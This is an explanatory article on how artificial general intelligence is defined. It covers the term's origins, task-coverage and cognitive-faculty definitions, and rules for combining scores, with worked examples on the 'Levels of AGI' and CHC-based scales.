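# How artificial general intelligence is defined: task coverage, learning ability, agency and AI services

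## Where the term came from and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence whose abilities are as general as a human's. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, which is software for one kind of job, such as playing chess. There is little agreement beyond that. According to *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), people mean different things by "human-level intelligence", and no test is universally accepted. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system does and still disagree over whether it is AGI. This disagreement came to matter more in practice in September 2026, with announcements that AGI had arrived.

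Most of the systems in dispute are language models or products that contain one. A language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. This also lets it answer questions, write code and issue commands to other software. A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. An AI agent is a system that works through a task step by step and chooses its own next action. Today, an agent is usually a model in a harness.

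### The term from 1997 to 2007

The earliest known use of the term is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a draft for a conference talk, which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud's examples include managing a mine, flying an airplane and planning a battle. Such systems need not copy the brain's design or be conscious, as long as they can do the brain's job.

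Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same term without knowing of Gubrud's paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-authored, dates this to 2001, while Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* puts it at "2002 or so". Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were then editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", was too provocative, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel saw two drawbacks in the existing term "strong AI": it implied that everyone else's programs were weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about machines having minds. Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only later. In a 2013 interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (MIRI), he said Gubrud had used the term "in passing",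 although the paper contains a full definition.

The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) defines an AGI system, "loosely speaking", as one that has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts", and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to it at its creation. The editors contrast this with narrow AI, which in their view made up most of the field's work at the time. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*) that the term caught on among researchers who thought projects like the chess computer Deep Blue no longer served the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" that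 split colleagues into those doing meaningful work and everyone else.

Both texts include breadth, learning and autonomy, but not with equal weight. Gubrud is explicit about breadth and about acquiring knowledge. Autonomy appears through the scenario of a war machine that runs itself but that its owners can send into action "without delay or resistance". Gubrud's systems work without supervision and have no purposes of their own. Goertzel and Pennachin's phrase "autonomous self-control" suggests more than that, though their preface doesn't specify how much more. The texts also differ on the comparison with humans. Gubrud measures AI against the human brain, while Goertzel and Pennachin reject the label "Human-Level Intelligence", arguing that people's competence varies enormously from task to task and that the label fits poorly with machines of a very different design. Many later definitions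 make one of these elements the main test.

### Six choices

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three parameters unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. A usable definition has to settle six things, explicitly or implicitly: the tasks or faculties that count, the reference human, the level, the role of learning, the role of autonomy, and the unit of assessment.

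A definition can list things people do or the mental abilities those things draw on. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, list ten cognitive faculties, among them memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. They hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can manage. Either kind of list has to include or exclude physical work. Gubrud's examples of mines and airplanes suggest including it. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper with a framework called "Levels of AGI", treats physical skill as adding to a system's generality but not as necessary for AGI. According to Mitchell, common definitions lost their connection to the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household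 tasks, according to the 2026 AI Index, Stanford's annual survey of the field, as cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). A definition that required competent housework would exclude robots like those, however good the software had become at mathematics.

Which humans to compare a system with is equally unsettled. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English uses literate, fluent speakers. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most adults in the world can't translate from Finnish, so a clumsy translation program would beat nearly everyone in a general sample but might still rank near the bottom among people who know Finnish. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from the variety among humans that "human-level" is a sociological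 comparison and can't support a theoretical definition. I think this goes too far, because the comparison is well defined once someone fixes a sample and a task list. The problem is that several samples are reasonable and they give different answers.

A definition also has to set the level of performance required. A system might have to match the median member of the reference group, a top expert, or everyone. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR's *AGI* quotes in an overview of definitions, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues think this wording best fits the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Legg's older formula, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, fits their 50th percentile.

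A definition has to settle whether to judge a system by what it can do today or by what it could learn to do. If learning counts, the definition also has to specify what learning is. A language model can use examples in its prompt, and its developers can train it further on new material or retrain it from scratch. It is far from obvious that all three should count as learning.

Aguilera Briones points out that a judge can apply a definition that requires autonomy or one that declares it irrelevant, but if the definition doesn't mention autonomy, the judge can't tell whether work that a person prompted counts. Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, which describes how people choose to use a system. On their account, someone could build an AGI and deploy it purely as a tool.

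A definition also has to specify the unit of assessment, which could be a model, a model with its harness, or a group of systems. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system with its built-in tools, since developers often don't disclose the inner workings and the parts may be hard to separate. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The choice of unit matters even more for Eric Drexler's proposal that general ability could lie in a collection of AI services.

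The table shows how four definitions handle the other five choices. None of the four draws a line between one system and several.

| Choice | Gubrud, 1997 | Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | OpenAI's charter, 2018 | "Competent AGI" in Morris and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Industrial and military work that needs a human mind | A variety of complex problems | Most economically valuable work | Most cognitive tasks |
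| Reference human | Unspecified | None | Unspecified | Adults with the relevant skill |
| Level | Equal or better | None | Better | 50th percentile or higher |
| Learning | Must acquire general knowledge | Must learn to solve new problems | Not mentioned | Must be able to learn new skills |
| Autonomy | Implied by the scenario | Required | Required | Not required |

### Four families of definitions

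Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, sorts the definitions in circulation into four families, which make a reasonable first map.

Task-breadth definitions require a system to perform any intellectual task a human can, at a comparable level. Gubrud's and OpenAI's definitions are of this type, with narrower task lists. These definitions are attractive because anyone can watch a system attempt a task and score the result. But the list of tasks has no natural end, and Kriuk notes that a very large collection of narrow abilities could come close to satisfying the definition without having whatever quality it was meant to capture.

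Task-transfer definitions are based on whether a system can learn any intellectual task that a human can, from a reasonable amount of experience. Murray Shanahan's 2015 version, which Morris and colleagues discuss, describes AI that isn't specialized for particular tasks but can learn as broad a range of them as a person can. Kriuk worries that broad enough training in advance can be mistaken for learning on the spot.

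Capability-ensemble definitions are checklists of abilities, such as planning, memory, perception and language. The ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues are one example. A checklist is useful for diagnosing where a system is weak. It is less clear that a system with every ability on the list would have general intelligence, or that the list could ever be complete.

Unifying-mechanism definitions define general intelligence by a single process that produces all the abilities, such as a universal method of inference or a learner that improves itself. Work by Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in the 2007 volume takes this approach. The editors valued it as a mathematical characterization of general intelligence but acknowledged that it supplied no practical design. Kriuk objects that the proposed mechanisms are often uncomputable or impossible to verify.

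OpenAI's charter adds autonomy as a condition to a definition based on breadth. Definitions in the other three families could include the same condition, so autonomy is not a separate family in this classification.

Aguilera Briones sorts definitions differently, by what each counts as an achievement, and checks one claim against all of them. The claim is that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones found that the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on graded levels, psychological test batteries or efficiency in acquiring skills, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without data on labor substitution. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the evidence predates the models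 of 2026, so the individual results deserve little weight now. The disagreement among the definitions is more informative, because each was applied to the same claim and evidence.

### Level and generality

How well a system performs is separate from how wide a range of tasks it can perform. A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic, but nobody thinks it is close to AGI. Goertzel distinguished "generality of intelligence" from "degree of intelligence" in a 2010 conference paper, and Morris and colleagues built their framework on a similar split. They define performance (depth) as how a system compares with humans on a given task, and generality (breadth) as the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level.

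Morris and colleagues place AI systems on a grid of performance and generality. They rate AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, as superhuman and narrow because it does this one task better than the world's top scientists. They rated the chatbots of 2023 as general but only "emerging", the lowest AI level, which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. Those chatbots could write short essays and simple code as well as a median skilled adult, but the overall rating depends on the minimum level a system achieves across most tasks.

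Performance and generality are separate dimensions, but the definition of generality depends on a performance level. For a fixed list of tasks and a fixed reference group, let g(p) be the share of tasks on which a system performs at or above the p-th percentile of that group. As p rises, g(p) can only fall or stay the same. For AlphaFold, g(p) is tiny at every p but holds steady up to the highest percentiles. For a 2023 chatbot, it starts high and drops steeply before p reaches 50. "Competent AGI" then requires g(50) to exceed some threshold. When the curves of two systems cross, which one is more general depends on the chosen value of p.

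Morris and colleagues don't name the threshold, but they expect it to be a very high percentage, probably short of 100, because individual people are generally intelligent and still fail at plenty of tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) objects that the grid has only two columns, narrow and general, and replaces them with five graded levels of generality. Finer grades help, but a single figure for breadth still doesn't show which tasks a system fails. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes current AI as jagged, meaning that it is remarkably good at some tasks people find very hard but prone to fail at others that look easy.

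Some critics reject the idea of generality. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", since different problems call for different and sometimes conflicting abilities. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds a mathematical argument from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. Both points count against a definition that demands unlimited generality, but they count much less against one that asks a machine to match the range of a human, since humans have that range despite the theorem. Goertzel concedes that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, but holds that some systems can still be more general than others.

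Kriuk uses "narrow" in yet another sense, for any system that a human has to adapt whenever its circumstances change. A chatbot that covers hundreds of subjects is narrow by this definition if people have to rewrite its prompts or retrain it for each new setting. Morris and colleagues would call the same chatbot general, because they classify systems by the range of tasks they can handle.

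## Human-level performance across tasks

Task coverage is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a stated human level. Several AI companies define AGI by task coverage. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares the wording of OpenAI's charter with wording from Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Microsoft describes the common idea of AGI as the point where an AI "can match human performance at all tasks", while Google DeepMind defines it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Microsoft's wording covers all tasks, the other two cover most, and only OpenAI's requires AI to outperform people. How much these differences matter depends on how a definition combines a system's successes and failures across tasks.

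### Tasks, bars and a combining rule

A definition based on task coverage needs a list of n tasks, a human bar for each task, and a rule for combining the results. Divide the system's score on task i by the bar for that task and call the result rᵢ, so that 100% means exactly human level. The rule turns the n ratios into one number, and the system counts as AGI if that number reaches a threshold. Three simple rules are:

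- the mean, (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n
- the share of tasks at the bar, which is the number of tasks with rᵢ of at least 100%, divided by n
- the minimum, which is the smallest rᵢ

A hypothetical office job has ten tasks. System A scores 120% of the human-level threshold on nine tasks and 0% on the tenth, answering the phone. System B scores 95% of the threshold on all ten.

| Rule | System A | System B | Winner |
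|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 108% | 95% | A |
| Share of tasks at the bar | 90% | 0% | A |
| Minimum | 0% | 95% | B |

An employer who already has a receptionist would prefer A, but one who wants to run the office without staff would need B. Neither system meets a definition that requires human-level performance on every task, because A falls far short on one task and B falls slightly short on all ten.

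A's lead on both measures depends on how the tasks are scored. A has the higher mean only because its scores above 100% on nine tasks make up for its zero on phone calls. If scores are capped at 100%, A's mean falls to 90% and B's is higher. A's lead in the share of tasks passed depends on exactly where the bar is set. If every bar were 5% lower, B would pass all ten tasks and A would still pass nine.

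The mean also depends on how finely someone divides the work. Suppose a second examiner replaces "answering the phone" with taking orders, handling complaints and booking appointments. The list now has twelve tasks, A fails three of them, and its mean drops from 108% to 90%, although A hasn't changed. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) calls a plain score of this kind "an unanchored average that changes arbitrarily with the sampling of tasks". It proposes grouping tasks by difficulty and looking at how success declines as they get harder. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) finds a similar ambiguity in counting uses. A language model that translates posts looks very general if its use is described as "social media" and very specialized if its use is described as "next-token prediction". An encryption algorithm would look even more general under the first kind of description.

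A system's lowest score doesn't change when someone splits a failed task into parts the system also fails. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) bases its scale on the lowest score. It sorts tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and scores each family by the system's worst result in it. A system reaches a level only if it clears the threshold in every family. The drawback is that extra tests can lower the score but never raise it, and almost any human would score zero on at least one test in a long enough list.

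*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses the generalized mean, which includes rules between the mean and the minimum. It raises each score to a power q, averages the results and takes the q-th root. Setting q to 1 gives the ordinary mean. Lower values of q give more weight to weaknesses, and as q goes to minus infinity the result approaches the minimum. If system A learns to handle phone calls at 30% of the bar, its ordinary mean is 111%, its geometric mean (the limit as q goes to 0) about 104%, its harmonic mean (q = −1) about 92%, and its minimum 30%. System B gets 95% every time, so A ranks higher under the geometric mean but lower under the harmonic mean.

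Fourati rejects the minimum as a practical measure because it rises only when the weakest ability improves, and the ordinary mean because it can hide an ability close to zero. The proposed score averages the results for all q from −1 to 1. This is a reasonable compromise, but the range is still a choice. No formula can settle whether strength at one task should make up for weakness at another, because that depends on whether someone else can take over the weak task.

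### OpenAI's "economically valuable work"

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this definition leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means.

"Most" in OpenAI's charter could refer to kinds of task, hours worked or wages paid. In a hypothetical economy where desk work accounts for 40% of hours and 60% of wages, and the rest is physical work, a system that beats people at all desk work but has no body would meet the definition if "most" is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours. If physical work is excluded, the same system would beat people at all the work that counts. Morris and colleagues note that the charter's wording might imply robotics, but they doubt that OpenAI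 meant this, since it closed its robotics division in 2021.

The economic value of tasks also changes, partly because of AI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider it highly likely that the cognitive work today's AI can do will become a cheap commodity, while tasks that still need people could become bottlenecks. If that happens, automated work will make up a smaller share of the economy's total value. A system that met the charter's definition at 2026 prices could then stop meeting it because its own success changed those prices. A list of tasks and wages from a fixed date would prevent this, but the charter doesn't include one. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but doesn't define AGI.

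Morris and colleagues also object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. They concede that the market captures part of the value of these abilities, for example through book sales or the success of a chief executive. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that a definition restricted to work of economic worth is clearly not general. This is a fair objection to the word "general", but paid work is the right set of tasks to measure for someone who mainly wants to know when AI could replace most workers.

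Morris and colleagues also worry that economic value seems to require deployment. A system might be able to do a job but not be deployed because the law or public opinion reserves that job for people. The charter doesn't have to be read as requiring deployment, because a system can outperform lawyers at drafting contracts in a test even if nobody ever deploys it.

### The "Levels of AGI" scale

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and concluded that a good one should follow six principles:

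1. It should judge what a system can do, without regard to how the system does it. Consciousness and humanlike understanding are therefore not requirements.
2. It should measure both generality and performance.
3. It should cover cognitive tasks and "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks are optional.
4. It should count demonstrated potential, whether or not anyone has deployed the system.
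5. It should use realistic tasks that people value, even when these are harder to score automatically than standard AI tests.
6. It should describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finish line.

The last principle leads to the performance scale below, which includes the paper's examples of narrow systems from 2023. Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" until Morris and colleagues renamed it in September 2025.

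| Level | Required performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Spelling and grammar checkers |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
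| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish (chess) |

For general systems, the rule for combining results across tasks is again a share ("most" cognitive tasks). Percentiles can be used for more kinds of tasks than ratios can. It's clear what typing at 120% of human speed means, but it's hard to say what 120% of a median poem would be. A percentile only requires judges to rank the system's work among people's work. However, it doesn't show how large the differences are. On a task that people do almost equally well, a tiny improvement can move a system from the 40th percentile to the 60th.

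Raters can also lose track of the reference group. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. But by their own rule, they should compare it with people who can draw, and beating most of the population is weak evidence of where it would rank among illustrators. They add that in practice the system may be only Competent, because most users struggle to write prompts that bring out its best work. A rating can therefore depend on the user's skill as well as on the comparison group.

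Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig also define AGI by task coverage, but they set a lower performance standard than this framework. They argued in 2023 that the leading language models of that year were already AGI because they could discuss many topics, carry out many tasks, work in several languages and learn from examples in a prompt. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is essential, but reply that a model that can write code without being reliably correct does not yet perform well enough for its breadth to count.

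### Five levels of generality

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to grade generality more finely than "narrow" or "general", because forecasting a system's impact requires knowing how general it is. Their scale has five levels above G.0, which is for systems that can't perform any task.

| Level | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
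| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that call for different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None given |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None given |

The criticism of the "Levels of AGI" grid is fair, because the grid has only two columns and places a Go program and a self-driving car in the same one. The criticism applies less to the definition behind the grid, which refers to a range of tasks that can be wider or narrower.

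The new scale, however, doesn't specify how well a system must perform. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at G.3, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit Claude 3.5 Sonnet with stronger reasoning, which they record on a separate scale for goal complexity. If the ten tasks in the office example each stood for one domain and together covered all human cognitive work, System A would be at G.4. System B would be at G.5 if 95% of the human bar counts as success, but the scale doesn't specify whether it does.

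The levels are also coarse in the range where people argue about AGI. G.4 begins at just over half of all domains and G.5 requires all of them, so a system that handles 55% of domains would get the same rating as one that handles 98%. The high but imperfect share that Morris and colleagues have in mind for AGI falls within G.4.

### The median adult, the expert and the best human

*Pathways to AGI* notes that the human in these definitions could be the best person at each task, a randomly selected person, or an average over all humanity. A definition that uses a randomly selected person must also specify how often the system has to win, because a system at the 60th percentile beats a randomly chosen member of the group about 60% of the time.

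The table shows how much the choice matters, using ten skilled fields such as medicine, law and programming. Each entry is the number of fields in which the system or person reaches the bar. System C performs at the 60th percentile of practitioners in every field. System D is better than anyone alive in six fields and useless in the other four. The third row is a human doctor who is at the 70th percentile of doctors and slightly better than the median adult in the other nine fields.

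| | Median adult | Median practitioner | 90th-percentile practitioner | Best human in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| System D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Human doctor | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

C covers every task if the bar is the median adult or the median practitioner, but none if the bar is an expert. D's coverage is the same at every bar, so its status as AGI depends on whether "most" means more than half or something closer to 90%.

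The doctor's row is a problem for definitions that compare AI with practitioners, as the "Levels of AGI" scale does, because no one has the relevant skill in more than a few professions. In skilled fields, a "Competent AGI" would therefore be more like the combined staff of a hospital, a law firm and a software company than like a typical person. Legg's formula, the tasks people can typically do, fits this level well for tasks nearly every adult can do, such as reading a map or following a story, but for specialist work the "Competent" bar is much higher than the formula suggests.

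*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition of AGI under which an AI must perform all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans". Morris and colleagues would class such an AI as artificial superintelligence (ASI), their term for a general system that outperforms everyone. Genewein and colleagues set a higher threshold for superintelligence, describing it as more cognitively capable than large organizations of humans. The same machine could therefore fall short of AGI under one definition and be well past it under another, because the definitions compare it with different people.

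The human-level bar also depends on what tools people may use. Morris and colleagues leave this open and suggest deciding it task by task. For a self-driving car, they think the useful comparison may be a driver with modern safety aids, since that is what the car would replace. If people may use current tools, the bar rises as those tools improve. If they may also consult the system being tested, they can at least copy its answers, so the system can outperform them only when they change its answers for the worse.

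### The open-ended list of human tasks

Because nobody can list everything people do, Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark", a collection of tests with an agreed procedure for adding new tasks. A tester can show that a system is not an AGI at some level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A system that passes the large majority of tasks, including new ones that testers add, has reached that level for practical purposes. Morris and colleagues accept that it might still fail a task nobody has tried, but at some point the remaining failures would be too unusual to matter.

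If a system passes all of 300 tasks drawn at random from a pool, a tester can be 95% confident that it would fail no more than about 1% of the pool. (The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tasks drawn.) A tester can therefore apply a definition based on the share of tasks passed even when the list of tasks is very long. A long list is still an obstacle for a definition based on the minimum score, because failing a single untested task could bring that score to zero.

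Sampling requires an agreed pool of tasks, though, and *The Relativity of AGI* argues that no standard distribution of human tasks exists. Aguilera Briones adds that people can widen or narrow the task set after seeing the results, and that the party claiming AGI often chooses it. A company could leave out tasks its model does badly, while a skeptic could keep adding them indefinitely. An independent body that fixed the pool before testing would remove much of this problem, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give different tasks, such as interpreting tax law and comforting a child.

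Lists of tasks can also become outdated as AI improves. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests for AGI: understanding a movie, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues thought that failing some of these could show that a system was not an AGI, but doubted that passing all five would show that it was. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has since written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many of them with versions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. So converting proofs no longer distinguishes people from machines, though cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen still does.

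New tasks also appear, such as supervising a team of AI agents. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* treats the growing list as a fatal flaw, because an evaluator could never finish testing. Dating the list solves this problem, since "human level on the tasks of 2025" is a fixed target, but it doesn't show whether the system will cope with the tasks of 2030. A living benchmark, updated as new tasks appear, can test this, though a system might then qualify one year and lose its status the next.

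### Collections of narrow programs

A developer could write a separate program for every task on the list and add a switchboard that sends each request to the right one. The collection could reach human level on every task even though each program does only one thing. Kriuk's worry about large collections of narrow abilities applies to this system. Training can produce something similar in a single model. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 argument that a developer can make a system skilled at a test with enough training data, without the system gaining any general ability to reason.

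If a definition judges capabilities and ignores processes, the internal design of a collection of specialized systems is irrelevant as long as the collection does everything people do. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) accepts that a general agent might be "nothing but a scheduler for a collection of specialized agents", and attributes the intelligence to the complete system. Aguilera Briones criticizes performance definitions but grants that they have a strong practical defense. Once a system produces expert-level work across a wide range of paid jobs, demanding some further kind of generality "looks like metaphysics obstructing an obvious practical fact".

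This reply succeeds only if the collection can do everything people do, which is much more than a fixed list of tasks because real work combines them. A collection of 1,000 programs allows almost a million ordered pairs, such as translating a contract and then checking it against local law. Even if only one pair in a hundred made sense, the developer would have to cover about 10,000 two-step jobs. Writing a program for each would be impractical. The alternative is a coordinating program that can interpret an unfamiliar request, break it into steps and notice when a step has gone wrong, but such a program would no longer be narrow.

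According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), a narrow system generally needs some human reprogramming when its context or instructions change even slightly. A collection of such systems would need the same maintenance in every part. Morris and colleagues consider the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. Their framework would therefore exclude a fixed collection, even one with a perfect score on the original list.

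Testers would see these failures in the machine's behavior, without looking inside it, as soon as they gave it a new combination of tasks or changed the conditions. The objection therefore defeats definitions that rely on a fixed, published list of tasks, but not the principle of judging systems by what they do. It also means a good test of task coverage has to include tasks the developers did not expect.

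## Human-level performance across cognitive faculties

Testers can't anticipate every task a system might meet, but they can test the cognitive faculties, such as memory and reasoning, that many tasks draw on. Taking minutes at a meeting, for example, requires recognizing speech, remembering the last few remarks, working out who disagrees with whom, and writing clearly. A system with all these faculties at human level should be able to take minutes even if nobody has tested it on that job. This inference fails if the tests leave out a faculty the job needs, or if the system can't combine its faculties.

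*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores a system on ten abilities and adds up the points. Burnell and colleagues compare a system with a sample of people on ten faculties and keep the ten results separate.

### Ten abilities and one total

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills. Physical skills don't count. The reference human is a single person, so a system doesn't need the combined expertise of specialists such as doctors and lawyers, as it would at the "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues. But a full score represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every area tested, which is a higher standard than a college degree.

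The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from more than a century of test results. They gave many people a range of tests and looked for scores that rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on others, the tests probably draw on the same underlying ability. CHC theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all major IQ tests given one-on-one now follow this scheme, explicitly or implicitly.

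Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities from the theory and give each one 10% of the total. These are their 2025 results, in percentage points:

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer high-school science questions | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
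| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
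| Speed | Name a color as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

People grade the tasks by hand. Some tasks have a pass mark on a published benchmark. For example, a score above 95% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, normally earns both points for arithmetic. Other tasks have only a description and a few examples. To judge whether the system's voice sounds natural, for instance, a grader holds a conversation with it. Graders can switch to better tests as they appear, and should rephrase questions in case a developer has trained a model on the originals. Two careful graders can arrive at different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this disadvantage and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable.

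GPT-5 has a jagged profile, with 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points for everything else. Its abilities are more uneven than the table suggests, because no ability can earn more than 10 points. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) note in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that the best language models of that year could solve enough olympiad problems to win gold medals, but such a model gets the same 10 points for mathematics as a highly proficient adult.

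A third of the 30-point improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from visual and auditory processing. The version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored couldn't handle images or sound. Long-term memory storage didn't improve. Khoja and Hiscott, one of whom co-authored the definition, expected ordinary engineering to close the other gaps but thought the memory gap needed a breakthrough.

Hendrycks and colleagues list scores for only these two models on the definition's website, so the systems of 2026 have no official score. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 in a harness would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but would still fall short of 100%. At least one of the 2025 zeros, GPT-5's score for adaptation (the card-sorting test in the table), looks out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues relate adaptation to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. According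 to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that benchmark, and 99.9% in a harness that improved its memory. But adaptation is worth only one point, so this result hardly changes the total.

### Ninety percent with amnesia

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can mislead. Suppose a system earns full marks on nine abilities and nothing on long-term memory storage. The rules for combining scores then give very different results:

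- ordinary mean: (9 × 100% + 0%) / 10 = 90%
- geometric mean: the tenth root of (1⁹ × 0) = 0%
- minimum: 0%

If this system worked in an office, it would need the same training every morning. A score of 90% understates how serious that flaw is. But 0% is also misleading, because a system that could do nothing would get the same score. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

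The choice of rule does not affect whether a system is AGI under their definition, which requires a score of 100%. The mean, the geometric mean and the minimum all reach 100% only when a system has full marks on every ability. The rule matters for describing systems that fall short, and for anyone who adopts a lower threshold. Khoja and Hiscott, for example, make a forecast for scores above 95%. Nine abilities can contribute at most 90 points, so a system above 95% must have earned more than half marks on the tenth, which rules out the system with amnesia.

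Fourati recalculated the published scores with a rule that penalizes weak abilities more heavily, the average of generalized means described in the previous section. GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's falls from 58% (the total in another version of the paper) to 24%. Fourati justifies the rule by arguing that the abilities depend on one another. For instance, reasoning needs working memory, so excellent mathematics can't make up for having no memory.

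That is a good argument against the ordinary mean, but there is little evidence that 24% is the right figure. Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. But the share of puzzles solved is a different quantity from the share of human abilities, so the numbers could be close by chance.

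The recalculated scores also depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A geometric mean is zero whenever any ability is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with 0.0001%, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A replacement value of 1% would be just as easy to defend and would give about 39%.

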